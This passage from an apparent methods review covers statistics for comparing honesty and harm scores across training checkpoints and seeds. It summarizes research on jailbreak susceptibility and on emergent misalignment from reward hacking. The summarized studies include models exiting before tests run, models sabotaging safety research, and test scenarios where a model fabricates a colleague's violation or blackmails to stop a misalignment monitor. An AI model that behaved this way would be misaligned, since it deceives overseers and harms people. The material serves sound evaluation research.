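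| Comparison | Measured change | 90% interval | Equivalence bound | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful against correct advice | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful against correct advice | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| Llama: correct advice against the unmodified model | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | 8.6 | 10.8 |

The comparison in the middle row probably failed to detect a real change. With reasoning off, Qwen's score fell by 15 points when 50% of the training answers were harmful and by 30 points at 75%, and a fall of about 5 points at 25% fits that pattern. Someone who saw only the middle row might have reported that training with 25% harmful answers did no damage.

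For the fall from 80% to 76% with a split of 12 to 8, the equivalence bound is 11 points. Whether a difference that large is acceptable depends on how the model will be used, and researchers should set a tolerable limit before they see the data. Kaplan used 5 points as a reference but did not fix it in advance.

### The same weights under different conditions

In the top row of the table, Qwen trained on data that was three-quarters harmful scored almost the same as Qwen trained on correct advice. But when Kaplan switched off the reasoning and asked again, the same weights scored 30 points lower than the reference. This fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 2% of medical questions outside its training data with reasoning on, and to 42% with it off.

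In two later experiments, the self-interest gap without reasoning was 21 and 23 points instead of 30, so the gap's existence is more certain than its size. A short stretch of reasoning, about 256 tokens (words or parts of words), reduced the gap to about 5 points.

Kaplan's finding of "no change" therefore applies only to Qwen with its reasoning on. It isn't clear why reasoning made such a difference. Kaplan suggests that the training examples mainly changed how the model answers directly because they contained no reasoning, or that reasoning gives the model's earlier safety training a chance to take effect. Reinforcement learning often trains the reasoning too, so its effects could follow a different pattern. Researchers should test checkpoints with reasoning on and with it off.

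The conditions can reverse the direction of a change. In the promise-keeping scenario of Højmark and colleagues, o3's late checkpoint broke its promise 47 points more often than the early one after the documents about finishing the task, but 15 points less often after the documents about honesty. A report that o3 became more or less honest between those checkpoints would be incomplete without the condition.

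The handling of replies that hit the token limit matters too. Kaplan allowed Qwen 8,000 tokens per reply and asked again, up to three times, if it ran out before answering. The unmodified model almost never ran out, but the correct-advice fine-tune ran out at least once on 30% of questions. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off after 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the 75% harmful fine-tune scored 4 points below the reference instead of 1, so discarding unfinished replies may have hidden part of the change. The same could happen in a reinforcement learning run if later checkpoints reason for longer.

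Scores for the unmodified Qwen also differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, as much as the smallest change the test could reliably detect. In one case, most of a 2.8-point gap disappeared when Kaplan set aside replies that took no position. The equivalence bound of 2.9 points in the top row doesn't include this server variation, so the uncertainty is greater than the bound suggests.

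### Testing many checkpoints and many traits

A training run may produce dozens of checkpoints, and each comparison between them is another chance of a false alarm. If a researcher made 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and nothing had changed, there would be a 64% chance of at least one significant result. Comparisons within a run aren't independent, because they share questions and often a starting checkpoint, and this usually brings the risk below 64% but not down to 5%.

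Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs produced at least one false positive in 19% of simulations, whereas independent tests would have done so in 26%. The *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, reduced the 19% to 4%.

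In real data from six models and 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons and three afterwards. Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing whether there are any differences among the models, then comparing pairs with a correction. The *Holm correction* is a good choice. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. It protects against false alarms as well as Bonferroni does and never finds fewer differences.

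Correcting for multiple comparisons makes changes harder to detect. Ten checkpoints and five traits make 50 comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.001. The minimum detectable change rises from 2.8 standard errors to 4.1, and detecting a change of the same size takes more than twice as many questions. Choosing a few comparisons before training begins reduces the number of questions needed. A team could name the change in honesty between the starting and final checkpoints as its main result and treat everything else as exploratory.

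Merging all the traits into one score would avoid the correction, but it can hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven traits on Qwen after fully harmful training. The combined score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, although self-interest had worsened by about 18 points.

### Picking the worst checkpoint afterwards

Suppose a run saves ten checkpoints and honesty doesn't change at all. Each checkpoint behaves like the model described earlier, with an expected honesty of 80%, and answers the same 100 questions once each. Random sampling gives each score a standard deviation of 3.2 points. On average, the lowest and highest of ten such scores are each 1.54 standard deviations from the true value, so a plot of the scores will typically have a low near 75% and a high near 85%.

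A researcher who notices this gap and runs an ordinary paired test on the two extremes will find a difference of about ten points with a standard error of 4.5. The difference will be statistically significant more often than not, even though nothing has changed, because the formula is valid only if the researcher chose the two checkpoints without looking at their scores.

Picking the largest of several noisy effects tends to overstate them, and new data corrects this bias. Kaplan picked self-interest and oversight for the main study because they had moved most in the preliminary run, then wrote new questions for both. On those questions, the self-interest effect shrank from about 18 points to 12 but remained clear, while the oversight effect shrank from about 16 points to 3. The preliminary interval for self-interest ran from 7 to 30 points, so chance could explain the drop to 12 without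 any selection, but we should expect some shrinkage when effects are selected this way.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the bias in 75 supervised fine-tuning runs on mathematics and commonsense tasks. They split the test questions in half, used one half to pick the most accurate checkpoint of each run, and compared that checkpoint with the final one. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the questions used to choose it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half. Almost all of the apparent gain was therefore luck, even though the best and worst checkpoints in a typical run differed by 3.5 points.

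Reports from reinforcement learning support the same conclusion, though they concern ability rather than honesty. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes training a search agent and choosing its checkpoints with about 36 questions per dataset. One checkpoint scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two question-answering datasets, then 55.6% and 35.0% on larger sets of 500 questions. The rankings of nearby checkpoints also flipped. Drops of this size are unsurprising because a 36-question test has a margin of error of about 16 points. However, this is one practitioner's experience, and a later re-test of the agent gave different overall totals.

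*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) finds that reporting each run's best checkpoint, instead of one at a fixed amount of training, raises scores by 1.7 to 2.0 points on average. Some of that increase may reflect a real improvement between the two checkpoints.

Papers differ in how they select checkpoints. *DyJR* (2026) picked them by their average score on the same mathematics tests it reported, with no separate validation set. This probably did little harm, because every method in the main comparison peaked at the same final step. *PragReST* (2026) is safer because it selects the checkpoint by a fixed rule, using a set of questions that shares no items with the final tests.

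A researcher measuring honesty and harm-avoidance can decide in advance which checkpoints to test, such as those at 0%, 50% and 100% of training. If an unplanned checkpoint looks alarming, the researcher should test both it and the comparison checkpoint on new questions. Re-testing only the alarming one would not correct the comparison checkpoint's score if that score was high by chance.

### Reading a trend from dependent checkpoints

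Each checkpoint is trained from the parameters of the one before. If a chance event in training makes a model less honest at step 200, it will probably still be less honest at steps 300 and 400. Five low scores in a row may therefore reflect one event, and counting them as independent would exaggerate the evidence for a trend. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a fitted line can understate that uncertainty for the same reason, because it assumes that the scatter around the line is independent from one checkpoint to the next.

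A better way to measure a trend within one run is to fit a line to each question's scores across the checkpoints, average the slopes, and calculate the standard error from how much the slopes vary between questions. If the questions come in related groups, the standard error should come from the variation between groups instead. This method treats the checkpoints as fixed and tests whether this run had a trend on questions of this kind.

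Fitting a slope to all the checkpoints also uses more of the data than comparing only the first and last. With 11 equally spaced checkpoints and the same 100 questions, the standard error of the estimated start-to-finish change falls from 4.5 points to 3.0. This gain depends on honesty changing fairly steadily. If it falls halfway through training and then recovers, the slope can be zero.

Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints is another way to reduce noise. Wang compared two training runs of a programming agent that began from the same checkpoint. In a paired test at one point in training, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors, too little to be significant. When Wang averaged each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors.

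Averaging also has some support in pretraining. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses comparisons between small models to predict which choice will work best at a larger scale. It reports that averaging scores over checkpoints improved these predictions by 2.4% across 30 tasks, but notes that averaging reduces only one of many sources of noise.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, averaged the parameters of the last four checkpoints instead of their scores. They used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how closely test scores followed the order of training. The correlation is 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher and near 0 if the scores fluctuate at random. Merging checkpoints raised it from 0.07 to 0.39 on a test of competition mathematics but lowered it slightly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

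Their calculation of the benefit assumes that the noise in neighbouring checkpoints is nearly independent. The more a fluctuation carries over from one checkpoint to the next, the less averaging helps. Merging parameters also creates a new model, which may be less honest than any of the checkpoints merged. For a disposition score, averaging the checkpoints' results seems safer than merging their parameters, as long as the researcher reports that the score covers a stretch of training rather than a single checkpoint.

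Averaging can also hide a short but real dip. If one checkpoint scores much lower than its neighbours, the researcher should test all of them again with new questions. The dip was probably noise if it disappears, but if it remains, it shows that this checkpoint was less honest. It doesn't establish a downward trend, since some early dips reverse later in training.

### What a significant difference leaves open

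Suppose the fall from 80% to 76% had come from 1,000 questions, with 120 answers changing from honest to dishonest and 80 changing the other way. The paired interval for the fall would be 1.2 to 6.8 points. If the researcher had chosen the comparison in advance, this would be good evidence of a real change in that run, but honesty might not fall in another run of the same recipe.

*Credit Where It Matters* (2026) trains agents for command-line tasks with reinforcement learning. It reports a standard deviation from three repeats of the whole test and states that this figure describes only one fixed checkpoint.

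Kaplan repeated three of the fine-tunes with a different training seed, and each pair of runs agreed within its margin of error. For Qwen with reasoning on, the self-interest changes were −12.1 and −12.4 points with fully harmful data, and −1.2 and −2.3 points with 75% harmful data. For Llama with fully harmful data, they were −30.6 and −25.3 points. But these were supervised fine-tunes, where both runs learned from the same fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it samples itself, so two runs can end up training on different material.

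## What a random seed changes in a training run

A training seed fixes a run's random choices by initializing the program's random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers, which the program uses whenever the training recipe calls for a random choice.

### Where the seed enters

Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WinDOM*, give an unusually exact account of what their seed controlled. They used GRPO to train a model with 2 billion parameters to click on the right part of a screenshot, and they ran this stage with seeds 42, 123 and 2024. The seed did three things:

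- It chose 8,000 training prompts from a pool of about 45,000.
- It set the order in which the model saw them.
- It determined the random draws behind the eight answers the model gave to each prompt.

All three runs started from an identical checkpoint.

Many teams train with LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices called adapters. Some of these matrices start with random values, which also depend on the seed. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used LoRA to study how training changes a model's answers to opinion surveys. Their three seeds changed the starting adapter weights, the order of the data and the answers sampled during GRPO, but every run used the same training examples, whereas each of the three seeds in the WinDOM study selected a different set of prompts.

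Two training runs with the same seed can produce different models. The rounding differences that can alter a model's answers at temperature zero also occur during training, where they slightly change the model's parameters. In large runs, some machines often generate answers while others update the model, so the answers in a batch can depend on which machine finishes first.

Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit of a network's starting parameters made two runs disagree as much as runs with different seeds. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated their experiment and confirmed that the variation comes from this extreme sensitivity rather than from any particular random choice. So there is little point in looking for a "good" seed to reuse elsewhere.

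### How a small difference can grow

Suppose a model takes a dishonest shortcut in 5% of its answers to one type of problem, and the shortcut earns a reward while honest attempts fail. If the model writes eight answers to one such problem, there is a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) that at least one takes the shortcut. When that happens in a run, GRPO reinforces the shortcut, and if its rate rises to 10%, the next group of eight has a 57% chance of containing it. In a run where none of the eight answers takes the shortcut, they all fail, every advantage is zero, and the rate stays at 5%.

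This gap between runs would soon close if the training data contained 1,000 such problems. About 340 of the groups, give or take 15, would include the shortcut in any run, so every run would learn it. Chance matters more when a behaviour is rare or has few opportunities to appear. If the model took the shortcut once in 1,000 answers and only 100 problems allowed it, the shortcut would never appear in 45% of runs.

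*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows that two runs can differ from the first batch. The runs used different seeds to train a model with about a billion parameters on school mathematics. After the program discarded groups whose answers had all earned the same reward, 184 of 256 entries remained in the first batch of one run and 112 of 256 in the other. Both runs roughly doubled their accuracy, but one peaked at step 150 and ended 3.3 points lower, while the other peaked at the last step.

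A run that has settled on one kind of answer may also be unable to switch to another. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on survey questions that most Republicans and most Democrats answer differently. A model given supervised training on only the Republican answers still leaned clearly Republican after GRPO on a corpus of only Democratic answers, probably because GRPO can only reinforce answers the model writes. A second round of supervised training reversed the lean with just 60% Democratic answers. The effect was weaker in the other direction, where GRPO moved a model trained only on Democratic answers as far as neutral.

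Still, small differences between runs often stay small. In the WinDOM study, the three runs differed by at most 0.9 points on each of three tests. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports average mathematics scores of 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5 from three GRPO runs. The spread was much larger in *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), which trained language agents to work on streams of incoming information. Across its three GRPO runs, the standard deviations on three measures were 5, 6 and 12 points. All of these scores measure ability, and a training method that reliably teaches a skill may not affect honesty as reliably.

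### Repeating earlier stages

The starting model for reinforcement learning also came from training runs that involved random choices. A researcher can repeat the reinforcement learning alone, all the training after pretraining, or the pretraining as well. Li Chen and colleagues repeated only the reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues repeated all the training after pretraining, with each stage starting from the checkpoint that the same seed had produced in the stage before.

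If every run starts from the same checkpoint, the spread between runs shows how reliably the training recipe works on that checkpoint, but not what would happen to another model pretrained in the same way.

Pretraining is expensive to repeat, so most of the evidence comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two of the 50 runs. But the models' answers to individual questions matched only moderately, with an agreement score of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

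Some recipes also depend on a *reward model*, which is trained on human judgements to score answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested in *Helping or Herding?* how much the reward model's seeds matter. They pretrained a language model five times and fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 were about equally accurate on new examples of the kind they were trained on, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

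These reward models disagreed more when a language model was trained against one of them, because the language model's answers moved away from the examples on which the reward models agreed. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, a workshop paper on the same work by Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, describes the resulting language models as heavily influenced by the reward model's pretraining seed.

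*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that reward models can disagree even when they share the same pretraining. It compared ten reward models that had the same frozen base model and training data and differed only in their final scoring layers. The variance of the rewards they gave to a single answer ranged from 3 to 14. Some of this variance may not affect training, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. For example, training is the same if one reward model scores every answer to a prompt two points higher than another does. Disagreement affects training when the reward models differ on which answers are better or by how much.

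A training recipe that scores answers with a fixed program, as in the WinDOM study, has no reward-model seed. But a program usually can't check whether an answer is harmless, so developers who reward harmlessness often use a model to score it.

### Which jailbreaks work on which model

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison of these levels for a safety trait in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They tested whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model with the same weaknesses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that phrase a harmful request to get past a model's refusals.

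Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of models with a billion parameters. It covers 25 *data recipes*, each a body of pretraining text with its own sources and filtering, and has three pretraining seeds for each. They gave each of these 75 base models the same safety training twice, using two post-training seeds, which produced 150 models. The safety training consisted of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They left out the later reinforcement learning stages of the procedure they were following because those stages add no safety data.

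The post-training seed set only the order of the training examples. A reinforcement learning seed also affects which answers the model learns from, so it could well have a larger effect than the one measured here.

Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. This gave every model a non-refusal rate on every prompt. If the same prompts break two models, these rates will be highly correlated. Random sampling pulls the correlation below 1 even for identical models, so Chang and colleagues applied a standard correction:

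corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(ρₐρᵦ)

Here ρₐ and ρᵦ are the reliabilities of the two models' rates, estimated by comparing each model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones. If the observed correlation is 0.90 and both reliabilities are 0.95, the corrected correlation is about 0.95.

| The two models | Corrected correlation | A prompt that breaks one at least 90% of the time does the same to the other | A 10- to 20-point lead of one jailbreak template over another reverses |
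|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different post-training seed | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Same data recipe, different pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Different data recipe and pretraining run | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Most of the drop comes from changing the pretraining run, and changing the data as well makes little further difference. The best of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the best in 67% of pairs after a new post-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. Chang and colleagues found the gap between the first two rows in all 25 data recipes. They also found it in smaller models and with a different set of safety data, but checked these on only one recipe.

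The judge missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, while an audit of its labels suggests 28%. But when two authors labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, models from the same pretraining run still resembled each other more than models from different runs did. The uncorrected correlations differed by 0.16 (interval 0.04 to 0.29).

How often a model breaks is separate from which prompts break it. If a new data order made a model slightly more compliant on every prompt, the correlation would stay near 1 while the average rose. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in average compliance between models (95% interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16% to 59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11% to 37%). These intervals are too wide to be certain which of the three matters most.

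A disposition score is used to estimate the average for a data recipe, and a single model's score gave a poor estimate. Its standard error was 3.4 points, almost as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation of the averages across recipes. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model each, they got the order wrong 23% of the time. Averaging over three pretraining runs per recipe would cut the standard error to 2.0 points.

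They also tested whether the seed determines a model's weaknesses. They repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, which gave the same starting weights and data order. After safety training, models from these same-seed runs had a correlation of 0.844. That is much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on that data recipe than to the 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run. The correlation was 0.822 both for partial reruns that shared only the starting weights and for those that shared only the data order, compared with 0.823 for runs that shared neither.

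These reruns cover a few base models from one data recipe, but they are consistent with the extreme sensitivity that Jordan confirmed. A model's specific weaknesses come from its particular run, and repeating the seed does not reproduce them. A developer who repeats only the reinforcement learning therefore does not vary the stage that, in these models, had the most influence on which jailbreaks work.

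### Is the spread real?

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much fine-tuning seeds affect harmfulness. They used supervised training to fine-tune two open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on each of two harmless sets of instructions and answers, with five seeds for each combination. They then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through one dataset, the share of fulfilled requests ranged from 73% to 82% across the five seeds.

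Some of the nine-point range across seeds is chance in the test. With 440 independent requests, a share of 78% has a standard error of up to 2 points. If five models were equally harmful, their scores would typically span 4.6 points, and would span nine or more about 1% of the time. If this were the only set of five runs, a nine-point range would be strong evidence that the seed matters. But it was the widest of at least 20 sets, counting two models, two datasets and five checkpoints, so we can't confidently rule out that chance explains all of it.

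Jordan argues that most of the apparent variation between training runs comes from how well each network happens to suit the particular test set, rather than how well it performs in general. In the main experiment, Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times and changed only the seed. Accuracy on 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points more accurate than average on the other half, so their advantage was mostly specific to the images in the first half.

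Two models that are equally honest overall can score differently on a short test, even if the test itself involves no randomness. They may lie about different topics, and the test may include more of the topics that one model lies about. Li Chen and colleagues attribute all of the variation between their runs to training, because repeated tests of one checkpoint gave identical scores. The models did differ, but identical repeat scores don't show that they would differ in accuracy on new questions.

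Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide similar evidence for misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, which makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics too. Their runs differed in how the learning rate changed over time, not in the seed. They looked for pairs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better harmlessness score, and reported the largest score gap on a 100-point scale:

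| Test questions | Gap on harmful-behaviour questions | Gap on everyday user questions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 15.7 | 18.8 |
| 50 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| 200 | – | 4.1 |
| 320 | 2.1 | – |

The models answered every question at least 50 times, so the large gaps on short tests came mostly from the choice of questions. Chance differences shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so if chance alone had produced the 15.7-point gap on 24 questions, we would expect a gap of about 4.3 points on 320 questions. The actual gap was even smaller. A researcher with only 24 questions might have concluded that one learning schedule was much safer than another.

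### Subtracting the noise

Jordan also gives a formula for separating the real variation from this noise. Suppose each run answers the same n questions. Let V be the variance of the runs' scores. Let N be the variance between runs on a single question, averaged over all questions. Then

true variance between runs ≈ n/(n − 1) × (V − N/n)

If each question's result varied independently from run to run, the scores would have a variance of N/n. Any variance beyond that means runs that lie more on some questions also tend to lie more on others, as you would expect if the runs really differed in honesty.

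For example, suppose five runs answer the same 100 questions and score 82%, 80%, 78%, 75% and 70% on honesty. Every run is honest on 37 questions, every run lies on 13, and exactly one run lies on each of the other 50.

1. The variance of the five scores is 22 squared points, a standard deviation of 4.7 points.
2. On a question where one run in five lies, the variance between runs is 0.2. On the others it is zero, so N is 0.10.
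3. N/n is 0.001, or 10 squared points.
4. The estimated true variance is 100/99 × (22 − 10), or about 12 squared points, which is a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

If the scores had been 80%, 79%, 77%, 75% and 74%, with the same pattern of answers, V would have been 6.5 squared points, less than the 10 that noise would produce. The data would then contain no sign of a real difference between runs.

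The subtraction also removes noise from randomly sampled answers. But when related questions change together, the formula would count that as a real difference, so the calculation should treat each group of related questions as one item. With only five runs, the result is also rough. In the first example, noise alone would produce a spread that large about 7% of the time.

For Jordan's image classifier, the subtraction reduced the standard deviation from 0.15 points to 0.03. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The subtraction reduced the smaller model's standard deviation from 0.80 points to 0.21, but it reduced the larger model's only from 2.24 to 2.08, so nearly all of the larger model's variation was real.

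In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek with three seeds, which set the starting adapter weights and the data order. The runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error of such a test at ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% margin, removing all the sampling error still leaves a standard deviation of about 4.0 points, so the difference between these supervised runs also looks real.

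The low-scoring run's errors also followed a consistent pattern rather than being scattered and unrelated. It scored 36% on logic questions, compared with 54% and 56% for the other runs, and left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 3% and 10%.

The jailbreak results support the same conclusion. Based on figures from Chang and colleagues, the average non-refusal rate had a standard deviation of roughly 2 percentage points when only the post-training seed varied. If responses to the 3,212 prompts had changed independently of one another, the standard deviation would have been at most 0.9 points. Many of the prompts share a template, which raises that limit somewhat, but the high correlation between these models suggests that the actual noise was far below it. So changing the order of the training examples probably had a real effect on how often these models complied.

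Noise is also a less convincing explanation when a test differs from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet and applied the subtraction to several test sets. On images similar to the training data, the true standard deviation was at most 0.07 points. On three sets that differed from it, the variance was at least six times as large. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models also agreed on familiar examples and diverged on new ones. Honesty tests are far from what a model trained on when the reinforcement learning used mathematics or programming, so we should expect more real variation between runs in honesty than in the rewarded skill.

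## How far honesty and harm scores have differed between repeated reinforcement learning runs

### Harmful behaviour after models learn to cheat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on programming tasks with flawed graders. A model could earn the reward without solving the problem, for instance by making the program exit before any test ran. Models that learned to exploit these flaws also misbehaved in situations unrelated to programming, such as by sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broadly harmful behaviour *emergent misalignment*.

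Outsiders cannot repeat those runs because the models and training environments are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion.

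Models in the prompted setting learned about the exploits from the prompt, which also included a request not to use them. Models in the synthetic-document setting first trained on about 70,000 invented articles and posts describing the exploits, and their prompt left the exploits out. A configuration mistake also produced a combined setting, with both the documents and the prompt describing the exploits.

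In the two settings with documents, Golechha and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning twice on each model with different seeds. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat in both runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did in either run. The amount of harmful behaviour that followed was less consistent. These are the pairs of runs for which they list both scores:

| Setting and model | Seed | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption | Average of six tests |
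|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, Olmo-7B | 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Documents, Olmo-7B | 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Documents, Olmo-32B | 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Documents, Olmo-32B | 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |
| Combined, Olmo-7B | 1 | 44% | 2% | 10.1% |
| Combined, Olmo-7B | 2 | 71% | 3% | 14.8% |

Each figure is the share of transcripts that a judge model labelled misaligned. Jose and Stastny (2026) describe their adaptations of the two named tests in *Shallow Beliefs*. In Frame Colleague, the model assists a trading firm that will expand its AI program if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and the model can fabricate a violation. In Monitor Disruption, it can use blackmail to stop the launch of a system that would detect misalignment.

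### Could sampling explain the gaps?

The Frame Colleague rates are all whole percentages, both odd and even, which suggests 100 transcripts per model. Jose and Stastny used 100 for their version. At that sample size, the 26-point gap between the first two runs has a standard error of 6.8 points. If the two models were equally likely to frame the colleague, a gap that large would occur about once in 7,000 comparisons. The 27-point gap in the combined setting would be rarer still. Sampling error would plausibly explain gaps this large only if each model had produced about 25 transcripts or fewer.

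The two Olmo-7B models differed in this scenario, since the second run scored 39%, outside the first run's 95% confidence interval of 56% to 74%.

Half the squared gap between two runs estimates the variance of a single run's score. Averaging this estimate over the two Olmo-7B pairs and subtracting the sampling variance gives a run-to-run standard deviation of about 18 points. Because there are only two pairs, the true figure could easily be half or twice that. The 10-point gap for Olmo-32B has a standard error of 5.6 points, so chance could explain it.

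Averaging over six tests hides much of this difference. Frame Colleague accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points in the first run's average, but a 26-point gap on one test moves the average by only 4.3 points. The second run also scored worse on the other tests, which narrowed the gap to 2.8 points, or about two standard errors. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the two runs were similar.

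The seed may not be the only reason for the differences. For all but one run, Golechha and colleagues picked a checkpoint by hand, just after cheating peaked, so runs that peak at different times are compared after different amounts of training. The choice of checkpoint could matter a lot, since one Olmo-32B run in the prompted setting learned to cheat and then stopped. In several long runs, the reward collapsed almost to zero before the model learned to cheat again.

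Scores also shifted in the control runs, which used the same reinforcement learning with the exploits disabled. The Olmo-7B control drifted slightly towards misalignment, which made the increase in the first Olmo-7B run less clearly significant, even though that run had one of the highest average scores in the study. Comparing the run with the model before reinforcement learning would have made this drift look like an effect of cheating.

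### Conclusions drawn from one run per condition

Variation of this size makes it hard to compare training recipes with one run each. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that *inoculation prompting*, telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable, prevents cheating from spreading into broader misalignment. Golechha and colleagues tested six prompts on Olmo-7B, with one run per prompt. Runs with the inoculation prompts showed the most misalignment on Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption. When a reader asked about this apparent conflict, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and fairly wide error bars made it hard to say much.

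Jose and Stastny, who used five runs per condition on a different model, did find that inoculation prompting worked.

Another finding from the UK study also rests on one run per condition. The model cheated without mentioning it in its written reasoning more often when training included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In a follow-up, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe this as a difference between two runs.

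Cheating doesn't always lead to broader misalignment. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, another open model, learned to exploit a varied set of programming environments through reinforcement learning alone, without synthetic documents or hints. Both cheated often, including in some unfamiliar environments, but scored close to zero on the same kinds of misalignment test, except that Kimi sometimes failed Monitor Disruption both before and after training. The difference from the earlier results might be due to the missing documents, the wider variety of exploits, the choice of models, or chance. If a recipe produced broad misalignment in one run out of three, there would be a 44% chance of seeing none in two runs.

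### A measure that changed sign

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. The model writes out its reasoning before deciding, and they tested whether that reasoning affects the decision. The test is related to honesty because reasoning that has no effect misleads readers about how the model decides, but it doesn't measure honesty directly, since a model can act on its stated reasoning and still deceive people.

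Mendi and Bent replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length and counted how many decisions changed. They then repeated the test but kept the first half of the reasoning. If the content matters, fewer decisions should change when half of it is kept. Before reinforcement learning, replacing all of the reasoning changed 40.3% of decisions, and replacing only the second half changed 27.7%. The difference, called the *dependence gap*, was 12.6 points.

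They then trained three runs with each of two rewards, one for correct decisions only and one that added a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning.

| Seed | Gap with the accuracy reward | Gap with the added bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.6 | +8.0 |
| 2 | −7.0 | +11.0 |
| 3 | +11.0 | +6.3 |

Judged on a single seed, the bonus would seem to help a little (the first seed), help enormously (the second) or do harm (the third). All six gaps differ significantly from zero, so testing more conversations would not have revealed that the result depends on the seed.

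The p-values imply a standard error of about 2 points for each gap. The standard deviation is 9.1 points across the accuracy runs, far more than evaluation noise could produce, and 2.4 points across the bonus runs, which noise alone could explain. Three runs per reward are too few to show that the bonus makes training more consistent. The averages of 2.9 and 8.4 points aren't clearly different either, because the spread between runs gives their difference a standard error of 5.4 points. Mendi and Bent conclude that comparisons between rewards should treat the run, rather than the test item, as the unit of inference.

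### Admitting failure across twenty runs

The strongest direct evidence comes from *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* by Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026). They studied *failure disclosure*, which is whether a model that has failed at a task admits it, rather than ending without comment or presenting the wrong answer as correct.

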